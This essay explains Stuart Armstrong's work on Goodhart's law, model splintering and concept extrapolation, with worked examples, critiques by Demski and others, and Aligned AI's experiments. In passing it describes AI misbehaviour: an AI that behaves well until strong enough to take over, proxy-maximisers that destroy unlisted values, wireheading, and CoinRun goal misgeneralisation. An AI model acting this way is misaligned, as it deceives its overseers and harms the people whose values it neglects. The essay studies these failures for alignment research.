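# Concept extrapolation as Stuart Armstrong's answer to Goodhart's law

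## Proxies, distribution shift and concept extrapolation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed a version of it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. People now apply it to school exams, hospital targets and the objectives engineers give AI systems. AI safety researchers worry about it because an AI that pursues a slightly wrong objective very effectively may do far more damage than one that pursues it badly.

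Between 2018 and 2022, Stuart Armstrong worked out a partial answer for the AI case. He was a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University group that studied large-scale risks. By September 2022, when the AI safety podcast AXRP published the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was "head boffin" at Aligned AI, a company working on concept extrapolation. He claims, roughly, that much of the failure happens because people leave things they know about their own values out of the objective.

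### The law and its two strengths

Goodhart described the law's origin in *Whither Now?* (1997), a memoir of his career. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he estimated how the demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971, since it could rely on interest rates alone if the demand for money was predictable. Within a couple of years, the estimate for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, no longer held, while the estimate for narrow money still did. In other developed countries too, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen. Goodhart turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia, saying that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for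 control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'*, on the auditing of British universities.

Armstrong's version distinguishes the true utility U, which scores outcomes by how well they match what people actually want, from the proxy V, a simpler score that somebody maximises instead. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), he described how a designer picks V because U is unknown or impossible to compute, and how optimising V then makes it a worse proxy for U.

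Armstrong pointed out in *All I know is Goodhart* (October 2019) that people use Goodhart's law in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the proxy V differs from the true goal U, so maximising one is not the same as maximising the other. In the stronger sense, maximising V too hard makes U fall. In his example of a factory, U is the number of nails and V is the number of straight pieces of metal. A very powerful AI maximising V would take control of more and more of the world's metal, and V would keep rising while the output of real nails collapsed, because heads and points don't increase V.

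### How optimising changes the situation

A commenter on that post gave a small numerical example. Suppose that U = x + 2y. So far, y has always been 10, while x has varied between 1 and 4 and is now 2. Because nobody has seen y change, nobody has noticed that it matters, and the agent (the person or machine making the choice) adopts the proxy V = x. The agent also doesn't know that x and y draw on the same resources, so x + y cannot exceed 20.

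| Stage | x | y | V = x | U = x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| Spare resources run out | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All gains lost | 18 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Until x reaches 10, the pool has slack, and each extra unit of x adds 1 to U. After that, each extra unit of x also uses up a unit of y, which adds 1 to U and subtracts 2, so U falls by 1. V rises throughout. If the agent had known U and had been able to raise y, it would have gone to the opposite extreme, with x at 0, y at 20 and U at 40.

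V was a reasonable choice of proxy because U was exactly V + 20 in every situation on record, so any change that improved V improved U by the same amount. The proxy failed because the agent optimised it. By pushing x to 20, the agent left the region where people had learned that V was a good guide and entered one where U equals 40 − V, so raising V lowers U.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of move a distribution shift, meaning that the situations a system faces no longer resemble the ones it learned from. The shift often comes from outside, as when a system trained in one country is used in another. Here the agent causes the shift, and optimising harder makes it larger. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats optimising an AI system's behaviour against a reward function learned from human feedback as a distribution shift.

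One remedy is to optimise less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI, on the grounds that some gap between proxy and goal is inevitable and strong optimisation could then end in loss of control. The small example shows why it is hard to set the limit. The agent should stop at x = 10, but only someone who knows about y and the pool can work that out. The agent should never have started if the pool is 12, and it need never stop if the pool is unlimited or y is worth less than x. The commenter concluded that knowing Goodhart's law exists is not enough to prevent the failure, which seems right for this case because the agent lacks a fact about y. Armstrong's approach is to get more such facts into the objective.

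### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Some proxies fail differently from x. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished four mechanisms of failure in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally. Height and basketball illustrate all four.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than a star who is 6 feet 3. This is the mildest kind of Goodhart problem, and nobody can avoid it entirely. Where it is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, though it will turn out less good than it looked.

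Extremal Goodhart arises because pushing a proxy to an extreme can lead to conditions very different from those in which people saw the proxy track the goal. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy may not change the goal. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall, but practising basketball will not make them taller. The problem disappears if one only selects people who already play well, since they do tend to be tall.

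In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with different aims learns what the proxy is and games it. For example, aspiring professionals might lie about their height. Strathern wrote about universities in 1997, and they still supply examples. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who fit their research topics to what they think journals expect, and managers and staff who work on the teaching indicators.

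The x and y example is extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant would class it as "model insufficiency", in which people base a simplified relationship on a system that nobody has yet optimised, and the simplification fails under the conditions that optimisation produces. Real cases often involve more than one mechanism. Garrabrant thinks the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind Goodhart's original law, but in Goodhart's own account, the Bank of England changed the system it was measuring. When it lifted its controls, banks began to compete for deposits with higher interest rates, to the point where some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. None of this required anyone to try to fool the Bank.

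### Why an AI's proxy is different

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argued that AIs do not have quite the same problem as central banks and companies. The usual case is a principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who has other aims. Both know roughly what the owner wants, which is for the company to succeed. Success is hard to measure, so the owner sets a measurable target, such as the share price, as a check on the manager.

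In Armstrong's account, V is an AI's actual goal rather than a check on it, so nobody has to be able to measure V. The difficulty is in defining U, because people cannot write down everything they value.

The designers of an AI therefore have an option that the company owner lacks. They can put their doubts into the goal itself, giving the AI their best guess V along with their uncertainty about how well V matches U. An owner who gave the manager a long, hedged account of success would only be giving a better-informed person more room to misbehave. The same approach works for specific instructions. An AI that treats "avoid X" as a complete rule will do almost exactly what it would have done anyway, stopping just short of X. If it instead treats the instruction as evidence about what people value, from people who tend to forget things, it has reason to be careful about more than X.

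The distinction may not be clean. One reader of *All I know is Goodhart* objected that nobody has access to U except through measurement. To find out what a particular person thinks is beautiful, an AI has to ask or observe them, and the result is a measurement of their sense of beauty. Trying to define U therefore brings back the measuring problem. Armstrong's argument also assumes that V is the AI's goal. Among Garrabrant's examples of adversarial Goodhart is an AI that does what people want while it is too weak to take over, and later does something else. Good behaviour in training would then be a measure that people use to check on an agent with other aims, which is the company owner's problem. The distinction holds for an AI that has the goal its designers wrote, but it doesn't help ensure that an AI has that goal.

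### When the variables are missing

Even then, doubts about V are useful only if the AI's model of the world includes the features that might matter. If the model contains x but not y, the AI can't consider the possibility that y matters, and caution about the weight of x won't protect y.

In his later work, Armstrong uses "model splintering" to mean the breakdown of the features or concepts a goal is built on when the world, or the AI's model of it, changes. "Concept extrapolation" means extending the old concept past that breakdown. He calls this "value extrapolation" when a goal rests on the concept.

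In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gave the example of temperature. People once had a single concept that covered both the feeling that it was hot and whatever in the weather caused that feeling. That concept now has two direct successors. One is temperature in physics, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy (roughly, the disorder of its parts). The other is the sensation, which neuroscience studies. The two can easily differ, as when a metal railing on a cold morning feels colder than a wooden bench at the same physical temperature. Someone who had asked a machine to keep a house warm when there was only one concept would now have to say which successor they meant, or find a policy that did well enough by both. The concept of energy carried over more easily from Newton's physics to Einstein's, where Armstrong sees a single clear successor.

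Moral concepts can splinter too. Armstrong's slides for *"Generalised" models*, from his Oxford years, set statements such as "Honour is vital" beside the succession of physical theories from Aristotle to quantum mechanics. Once honour splits into, say, reputation and honesty, a person who believed that statement has to work out what it now means.

The x and y example has the same structure. As long as y stays at 10, past experience fits x + 2y, x alone and x − 5y equally well, if we can add a constant to each. Once y changes, the three formulas can rank outcomes differently, and we can't tell from the old data which of them was the real goal.

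Armstrong came to put more weight on this over time. In 2018 he wrote that ordinary expected utility maximisation, choosing whatever does best on average over the possibilities, "can work fine" if the designers account for all their knowledge and uncertainty. He added the caveat that the AI in his model started with a list of 1,000 variables that people might care about, and he asked what would happen without the list. In April 2019 he went further, writing that if people handled their uncertainty well "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". That December, in *When Goodharting is optimal*, he traced the fear of Goodhart's law to key information about the reward that people have implicitly but haven't been able to include. He published a long post on model splintering in August 2020.

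*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (July 2021) turned the caveat into a firm limit, stating that the Goodhart problem "will always remain" if the AI misses some of the key variables. Armstrong quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, as the agent in the example pushes y to zero. He illustrated the limit with an AI whose target refers to world GDP and human survival. No function of those two quantities, however carefully hedged, will lead it to protect human happiness. He gave this as his reason for studying model splintering, since he thought an AI should be able to add variables as its power and knowledge grow.

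So the answer has two parts. For variables the AI already knows about, the designers represent their uncertainty in the objective, typically as a Bayesian mixture, which is an average of candidate utility functions weighted by probability. If variables are missing, the AI has to discover them and then extend the old concepts to situations where they vary.

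## Building uncertainty about human values into the objective

Armstrong's 2018 defence of expected utility maximisation rests on a small model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. The model has 1,005 variables that people might care about, all of which start at 0 and can only go up. The AI knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to divide among the variables, and each further unit spent on a variable raises it by less than the one before.

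Armstrong's numbers fit a rule in which a variable's value is the square root of what the AI spends on it. He says spending 200 on a variable gives it a value of about 14, and the square root of 200 is 14.1.

### Three objectives for the same AI

Suppose the designers choose the mean of the five known variables as their proxy. The AI spends 200 on each of the five and nothing on the 100 other things people care about, which stay at zero. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth describes a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which states that when resources are limited, maximising a proxy that leaves things out pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, as happened to y in the earlier example. Neth adds that this is harmful only if the omitted features matter enough, for example if losing one entirely would leave the world worse than it is now.

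This proxy leaves out the designers' knowledge that another 100 variables matter. They could instead tell the AI to maximise the mean of all 105 variables that people care about. The AI can't calculate that mean, but it can calculate its expected value. Each unknown variable has a one in ten chance of mattering, so raising it is worth a tenth as much as raising a known one. The best plan then raises each known variable to 8.2 and each unknown one to 0.82. There are so many unknown variables that they still take up two-thirds of the budget.

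Armstrong still thought this missed the fragility of human value. An outcome can be good in most respects and terrible overall because it lacks one important thing. He therefore tried a third objective, the expected value of the lowest of the 105 variables. Any variable the AI neglects might be one of the 105, and neglecting it saves very little, so the AI spends almost exactly 1 on each variable.

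| Objective | Each known variable | Each unknown variable | Expected mean of the 105 | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These figures follow from the square-root rule. (Armstrong gives about 0.13 where the table has 1.17. His figure doesn't fit the rule, though his description of the spending does.) Most of the improvement comes from including the unknown variables at all. Switching from the mean to the minimum then raises the worst-off variable only from 0.82 to 1.0, and the known variables lose most of their value.

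The result also depends heavily on diminishing returns. If every unit of spending raised a variable by the same amount, an AI maximising the expected mean would put its whole budget into the known variables, since they are ten times as likely to matter, and would ignore the other 1,000 even though it represented its uncertainty perfectly well.

### When some values are expensive to protect

The gap between the mean and the minimum widens much further when some variables need more investment than others. Armstrong made some of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning that they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. If there are 40 stiff variables, an AI maximising the expected mean leaves them at about 0.02, and its score drops only from 1.17 to 1.15. But there is a nearly 99% chance that people care about at least one of the variables it neglects.

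An AI maximising the expected minimum raises all 1,005 variables to 0.62. It spends more than 60% of its budget on the 40 stiff ones, about four of which will turn out to matter.

Armstrong reported that this AI mostly neglects the stiff variables when there are only a few, gambling that none of them matters, and protects them fully by the time there are about 40. That doesn't quite follow from his description. If stiff variables take 40 times the resources, the AI should protect even one, since protecting it scores 0.98 and gambling scores 0.90. The switch comes at about 40 variables if stiff ones take 1,600 times the resources, which would happen if the same resources produced a fortieth of the value. With 40 stiff variables, every variable is then at 0.12. An AI with this objective therefore weighs the resources needed to protect something against the chance that people care about it,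 and gambles if protection takes too much.

Armstrong thought a softened minimum would also work, and would allow less conservative trade-offs. One reader suspected that real human values involve too many variables for any AI to do the calculation. The model doesn't solve that problem, or the problem of variables missing from the list.

### What an AI can learn from Goodhart's law alone

The AI in the 2018 model starts with a lot of information. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong instead considered an AI that knows its proxy V and that Goodhart's law exists, but nothing else about the true utility U.

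The error, W, is U − V. The AI tries to maximise U, so it maximises V plus the expected value of W. If it knows only that V is imperfect, it may consider every possible error W as likely as its opposite, −W. The expected error is then zero, and the AI maximises V just as it would if it had no doubts about V.

The nail factory, where U counts nails and V counts straight pieces of metal, shows what is wrong with treating W and −W alike. If the error ran the other way, the true utility would be V − W, which equals 2V − U, or twice the number of straight pieces of metal minus the number of nails. Someone with that utility function would want a world full of straight metal pieces without heads or points, which is not why anyone runs a nail factory. People who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe the stronger version of it, which rules out candidates like 2V − U.

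In symbols, let π₀ be some default policy, such as running the factory normally, and let π* be the policy that maximises V. The belief is that U is lower under π* than under π₀. Substituting V + W for U gives

E(W | π₀) − E(W | π*) > E(V | π*) − E(V | π₀).

In other words, the error must fall by more than the proxy rises. If maximising V would raise the metal count from 100 to 1,000,000, the AI can discard every candidate in which W falls by 999,900 or less. The expected error is no longer zero, so the AI no longer simply maximises V. The restriction is tighter for more powerful AIs, because they can push V higher.

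However, a reader pointed out that this restriction excludes very little, because it concerns only one policy, π*. Unless the AI knows something about how errors under different policies are related, it can look for a quite different policy that also pushes V absurdly high, and it has no reason to reject that one. An AI that has learned not to fill the world with metal rods might fill it with wire. Armstrong agreed, replying, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". The reader suggested assuming that *every* policy with too high a V is bad, but suspected this might just be a complicated way of telling the AI to stop when things are good enough.

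### When it is right to back one candidate

Ignoring a plausible candidate for the true utility can be the right choice. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong described a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. It has two candidate reward functions: U_L gives it 1 for every turn in the left-hand square, and U_R gives it 1 for every turn in the right-hand square. Neither rewards the centre square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to U_L being correct and 49.9% to U_R, and it has no way of learning more.

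Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever, even though U_R was almost as likely. A robot that shuttled between the two ends would spend half its time in the centre, and its expected reward would fall from about 0.5 per turn to 0.25. Armstrong argued that even someone who wanted U_R should accept the rule "pick the more probable candidate" if they didn't yet know which candidate that was and each was equally likely to come out ahead, though they would object once they saw that U_R was less probable.

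Armstrong thought human values differ from U_L and U_R partly because they have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If the robot's reward for staying in a square shrinks even very slowly, say to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there, its best policy is to keep going back to both ends. This holds whatever the probabilities of U_L and U_R, as long as neither is zero.

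The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. Suppose another square gives a reward of 0.7 under U_L and 0.5 under U_R. Staying there has an expected reward of 0.60 per turn, so the robot prefers it to the left-hand square. If the extra square instead gives 1.5 under U_L and −0.1 under U_R, the expected reward is 0.70, and the robot goes there even though it scores worse under U_R than if it had done nothing.

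Armstrong concluded that people shouldn't "unduly fear" Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

1. The AI maximises a Bayesian mixture of the candidate reward functions, not just the most likely one.
2. An ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the AI's way of learning doesn't penalise its probability.
3. The designers normalise the candidates, which means putting them on comparable scales.
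4. If the ideal reward function has diminishing returns, the designers include this fact explicitly.

Without normalisation, a candidate with a 1% probability could count as much as one with a 100% probability, just because its numbers were 100 times as large. The AI would also tend to put its effort into whichever candidates were easiest to score highly on.

Armstrong thought the second condition was the hardest to meet. Human values are complicated and proxies tend to be simple, so a learning process that favours simple explanations will give the right answer too little probability. The fourth condition may be nearly as hard. A reader noted that an AI might struggle to infer how fast returns diminish, and that the candidates whose returns diminish slowest would probably dominate a plain average. Armstrong proposed normalising those too, but the designers would still have to choose the scale.

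### Demski's objections

Six months earlier, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski had questioned whether a mixture helps as much as Armstrong said. Demski, then a colleague of Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observed that an average of utility functions is itself a utility function. If each candidate is somewhat wrong, the average will probably be somewhat wrong too. It may be closer to the truth and survive more optimisation before it breaks, but it could still break just as badly in the end.

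Demski also argued that giving the true utility a reasonable probability does not guarantee it a reasonable share of what the AI produces. The probability only sets the rate at which the AI trades one candidate utility against another. Suppose all the candidates run from 0 to 1 and the true one has a probability of 0.4. A compromise plan that scores 0.5 on every candidate has a probability-weighted average of 0.5. A plan that scores 0 on the true utility and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, so the AI chooses it.

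Only a weight above one half rules this out. With a weight of 0.6, for instance, the AI could get an average of at least 0.6 by fully satisfying the true utility (if that is possible), so it would never choose a plan that scored less than a third on that utility.

This is a worst case. Demski expected the real situation to be better, since the likely candidates all have to fit the same evidence about people and should agree on a lot. But they will agree most about familiar plans. There are far more unfamiliar plans, and a powerful AI can search through them for one that most candidates rate extremely highly. Those ratings can outweigh a terrible rating from the true utility. One reader proposed that the AI should ask people before doing anything so controversial. Demski agreed that it would investigate, but said it would eventually stop, and that the remaining candidates might be ones that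 no available evidence could distinguish.

Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If that utility drops steeply when a key variable is lost, a compromise that keeps the variable will be nearly as good as the best outcome. In the example above, the compromise might score 0.95 instead of 0.5 on the true utility. Its average would then be 0.68, and the AI would choose the compromise over the plan that scores 0.6.

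This looks like a good reply, though steep losses in the true utility alone aren't always enough. If the true utility had a weight of only 0.1, the compromise would average about 0.55 and the plan that sacrificed the true utility would average 0.9. The compromise is again the better plan if the other candidates have steep losses too, because it then scores 0.95 on all of them. The 1,005-variable model works for this reason. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 variables out of 1,000, so the true utility has a tiny weight, but the AI still protects it because every candidate is a minimum over some set of variables, and the sets overlap. So the weight of the true utility matters much less than whether the designers got the general shape of human values right. Demski was unsure about making assumptions about resources, and hoped for a better argument based on how the AI learns its candidates.

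Demski's remaining objection concerned realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the AI considers. Guarantees for Bayesian reasoning often depend on this assumption. But the AI is a small part of the world it is reasoning about, so the world is bound to be more complicated than any set of hypotheses the AI can hold. If none of its hypotheses is correct, its beliefs may keep swinging as new evidence comes in. People may not even have a utility function, in which case no hypothesis about that function would be correct.

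Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability. He planned to get it by defining a person's utility function as the output of a specified process that applies stated assumptions to observations of the person. The right answer is then among the candidates by definition, provided the set of candidates is enormous. This seems to move the difficulty to choosing the process, since even a bad process would produce an answer that was correct by definition. Armstrong's conclusion was more cautious than in April, when he wrote that no Goodhart problem would remain. He thought he and Demski agreed that extra information could reduce the problem, but "it's not clear whether it can be completely resolved".

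A group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, later came to a similar view. Their *AISC team report* (2023) argues that an AI with ideal beliefs about the true utility should simply maximise expected utility. A real AI can only estimate those beliefs, so the expected utility it calculates is a proxy for the one it ought to maximise, and Goodhart's law applies to that proxy too. The group hoped that the gap between the two would at least be smaller, but doubted that adding beliefs about the AI's own beliefs would shrink it further.

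### A mixture or a hard minimum

If the probabilities are the weak point, the AI could ignore them. It could judge each plan by whichever candidate rates it lowest, and choose the plan whose lowest rating is highest. This hard minimum differs from the expected minimum in the 2018 model, which takes the lowest variable within each candidate and then averages over the candidates. Demski mentioned an intermediate rule that multiplies the candidates together, each raised to the power of its weight. A plan that scores 0 on any candidate then scores 0 overall, though Demski expected this rule to have problems too.

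In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong compared the mixture with the hard minimum. He assumed that the AI knows all the variables but is unsure what role they play, and sorted them into three groups. Some may be valuable in a roughly linear way. Some may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds. Others, such as those tracking suffering, may be disastrous if they go negative. In each group, only some of the variables really play that role, and the AI can't tell which. A candidate utility function picks out a possible set from each group and scores an outcome as

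(sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if all the necessary variables are above 0, otherwise 0) − (sum of e⁻ᵛ over the dangerous variables v).

Suppose n of the N possibly necessary variables are truly necessary, so each has an n/N chance of being necessary. If one of the N drops below zero, the mixture loses that fraction of the value in the first bracket, while the hard minimum loses all of it, however small the chance. In Armstrong's extreme case, only one of a trillion trillion variables is necessary, but an AI using the hard minimum must treat them all as necessary.

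The problem is worse if one of those variables is already negative. The AI's worst-case score from the valuable variables is then zero whatever it does with them, so it would give up nearly all of their value, however large, for a tiny chance of making the negative variable positive.

Armstrong's main argument for the mixture is more general. Anyone who prefers the minimum presumably has a reason, such as a particular disaster they think the mixture would allow. They can estimate how bad that disaster would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, then include those estimates in the mixture. He admitted that he had not fully proved that this always works.

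The mixture can also work with somewhat inaccurate probabilities. If the designers think that 20 variables are necessary when only 10 are, they overstate a penalty by a factor of two, which usually does little harm. Putting a variable in the wrong group is far more dangerous, because an AI that mistakes a necessary variable for a merely valuable one may trade it away and end up with nothing. The hard minimum doesn't prevent this, since it uses the same groups.

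Armstrong acknowledged one practical argument for the minimum. People may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, and a crude rule could be safer than a sophisticated one with mistakes in it. He still thought the mixture was likely to be safer, because the minimum definitely fails in some cases and designers can build most of its insights into a mixture.

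## Extending a concept when the training data no longer settle it

In the 1,005-variable model, the AI's designers had listed everything people might care about, so the AI could protect things without knowing whether people cared about them. Without that list, the AI has no candidate values to be uncertain about. Armstrong suggested in 2019 that an AI should treat instructions as evidence about what people value, which is one way around this problem.

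### The baby and the vases

In his example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a flag, and it loses a little reward each turn. With no other instructions, it drives over a baby on the way. If the designers penalize crushing babies, the robot steers around the baby but drives over some vases, which people also value. AI safety researchers call the new route the closest unblocked strategy.

Armstrong wanted the robot to generalise from a few objects that people had labelled. Suppose it learns that people value about one object in six, and value each of those a tenth as much as a baby. Crushing an unknown object is then, on average, a sixtieth as bad as crushing a baby. Even if the robot doesn't know what a vase is, it will go around one whenever the extra turns are less bad than that.

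People may misjudge the share of unknown objects that they value. Suppose they start with an estimate of 1/12 but, in hindsight, value one in three. After the robot crushes too many things, they raise the estimate to 1/9. After several reminders that they keep underestimating, they raise it to 1/6 and stop there. Because every correction has fallen short, the robot raises the estimate to 1/3 itself. It will now make a detour four times as long to save an unknown object as it would have at 1/12, and it chooses a route that risks crushing only one. Armstrong compared this to the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long a project will take even when they try to allow for the fallacy, but they can do better by checking how long similar projects took.

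Armstrong assumed that the robot would arrive at 1/3. The estimates 1/12, 1/9 and 1/6 don't show where to stop, so the robot would also need a record of how often people objected after it crushed something. A bigger limitation is that the robot already has the concept of an object and knows to estimate the share of objects people value. Armstrong noted that people might value some objects only in pairs, or might care only that one of each kind survives. A robot that estimates a single share can't represent either possibility. One reader asked how an AI could discover that people had wrongly given some harm a probability of zero, and Armstrong replied that this part of the idea was still underdeveloped.

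### When a reward splits

In his 2020 work on model splintering, Armstrong gave a formal account of what happens to a goal when an AI's model of the world gains new features. A model has three parts:

M = {F, E, Q}.

F is a set of features, E is the set of environments where the model applies, and Q is a probability distribution that relates some features to others. In a simple model of a gas, F consists of pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. E covers ordinary conditions, and Q is the ideal gas law, which gives any one of the four from the other three.

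A refinement of M is a new model, M*, that covers at least the same environments and does better in some way, such as predicting more accurately. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by including the volume of the molecules, which differs from gas to gas. The old description "a litre of gas" becomes "a litre of nitrogen" or "a litre of oxygen". A map, q, takes each new description back to the old one by dropping the extra detail.

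Now suppose that R is a reward defined on the old features. A reward R* on the new features is a "refactoring" of R if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that corresponds to an old one. Many different rewards can satisfy this condition, because it places no limit on R* anywhere else.

For example, an AI might learn to sort red cubes from blue eggs. In training, the cubes are all smooth and dark, while the eggs are all furry and glow. The reward is the number of red objects. Once the AI's model includes all four features, the reward could be

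a × red + b × smooth + c × cube + d × dark

for any weights that add up to 1. One possibility is −1 for red, ½ for smooth, 1 for cube and ½ for dark. This gives every object in training the right score, but a smooth, dark, *blue* cube would score 2, and a furry, glowing, *red* egg would score −1. If the reward really is about colour, they should score 0 and 1.

Armstrong says that a reward splinters when it has several natural refactorings that disagree in the new environments. Extra features don't always cause this. If some cubes turn out to be reddish purple and some eggs bluish purple, the natural refactorings still agree about every object. The refactorings have to be natural because otherwise "count every red object except that one" would qualify, and almost every reward would splinter. But Armstrong had no exact definition of "natural" beyond some kind of simplicity.

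An AI can also miss an ambiguity in its reward if it compares each new model of the world only with the previous one. Suppose it knows only about colour when it first meets the wider world. The one natural way to extend its reward is then to count red objects. If it later learns about shape, it carries over that interpretation and sees no ambiguity, although nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. Armstrong's solution is for the AI to also compare each new model with its original training situation.

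On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong said the formalism was general enough that he could easily build toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He didn't know if it was useful except as a thinking tool, and he thought experiments would have to show how hard it is to extend real human values.

### Generating readings and choosing between them

In Armstrong's procedure for concept extrapolation, an AI detects that its training data no longer settle what its goal means and generates several candidate readings. It then either asks people which reading they meant or combines them conservatively by choosing actions that are acceptable under all the readings.

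The AI needs a way to decide which readings are worth generating. Armstrong's example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image shows either a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", or a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that would be enough to sort the images. If the AI then sees unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. If it instead sees images in which the left and right halves of a digit don't match, it should consider different readings. Unlabelled data can therefore show which features vary independently, but not which of them people care about.

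Armstrong thought it was harder to get the right interpretation of a goal among the candidates than to choose it. Consider an AI that has learned its goal from videos of happy people. The interpretation that best fits this data is "make videos of happy people", and an AI that followed it might fill the universe with videos. But "make people happy" also fits, and Armstrong believed, though he said he hadn't proved it, that an AI with a good model of the world would find this interpretation fairly easily.

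If the AI has both readings, it could maximise the sum of their logarithms, which gives each one diminishing returns. If output under each reading is proportional to the resources spent on it, the AI then spends half its resources on videos and half on people, however few resources each video takes. This is wasteful, but much better for people than videos alone. Armstrong also hoped to exclude the video reading directly as a case of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the measurement of its reward instead of achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. He gave 40% odds that a formula could identify wireheading clearly enough to exclude it.

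Asking people is simpler, but Armstrong called it a "practical stopgap for current systems". One reader pointed out that an image classifier can show people two pictures, while an advanced AI might have to ask about two abstract concepts that nobody else understands. It could use its intelligence to work out how to explain them, but only if it already had the goal of learning what people meant.

### Scalpel, laser or acid

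In an earlier example of Armstrong's with richer training data, an AI learns to treat cancer from records of surgeons cutting out tumours with scalpels. Each operation has a score based on how few cancerous cells remain. The AI could copy the surgeons, which is fairly safe but won't make it much better than they are. It could also cut out tumours with a laser or dissolve the patient in acid. These new methods would both score well, with acid scoring higher than the laser or the scalpel.

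To tell them apart, the AI looks at which other features accompanied high scores in the records. Patients whose operations went well were more likely to survive the operation and to be alive years later. They also thanked their surgeons more, paid more tax and had more dementia, partly because they lived longer. They complained more about pain, since patients whose operations had failed complained about other things. If the AI raises the score while keeping all these features at their usual levels, it will choose the laser over the acid.

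But it will keep the bad features too. Armstrong's AI would deliberately cause some excess pain, avoid lowering the risk of dementia, and prod its patients to thank it and fill in their tax returns. If it put too much weight on keeping everything the same, it would go back to operating with a scalpel.

Armstrong proposed that people say which features the AI can safely change. For example, they might describe an even better operation, with no pain, a quick discharge and a low bill. The AI would then reduce pain gradually and stop when the other features that normally go with being pain-free began to disappear, well before the patient was "drugged out every moment of their life". It would also start with small changes, because people are likely to be overconfident about what they have approved.

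A simple version of this idea in Armstrong's 2020 formalism adds log Q(e) to the reward, where Q(e) is the probability of outcome e in the training environment. This penalises unusual outcomes. He noted that it breaks down if time is one of the features, because every date after training is unusual. Designers therefore have to specify which features may change, which brings back part of the problem of writing a list. The method also depends on what the records contain, because if they contained only cell counts, the AI would have no reason to prefer the laser.

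### Experiments with images and a game

Aligned AI's HappyFaces benchmark, from 2022, tests whether an algorithm can generate the right interpretations of its labels. Each picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so the labels fit both the expression and the word. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word. The algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without being told which combination any unlabelled picture shows.

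The task gets harder as mismatched pictures become rarer. Aligned AI's algorithm scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. Two classifiers that both read the word would average 75%, since one would always be right and the other half the time.

Fixing the number of classifiers at two in advance helps the algorithm. Armstrong said on AXRP that this number reflects a human judgement about which features are important. A reader of the benchmark's announcement thought the task was closer to ordinary clustering, in which an algorithm would sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and then use the labels to identify two of them. The reader added that an AI prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers.

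Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player wins by reaching a coin, to test an agent that acts on its readings. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right learn to go right, and they ignore the coin when it is elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this result to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

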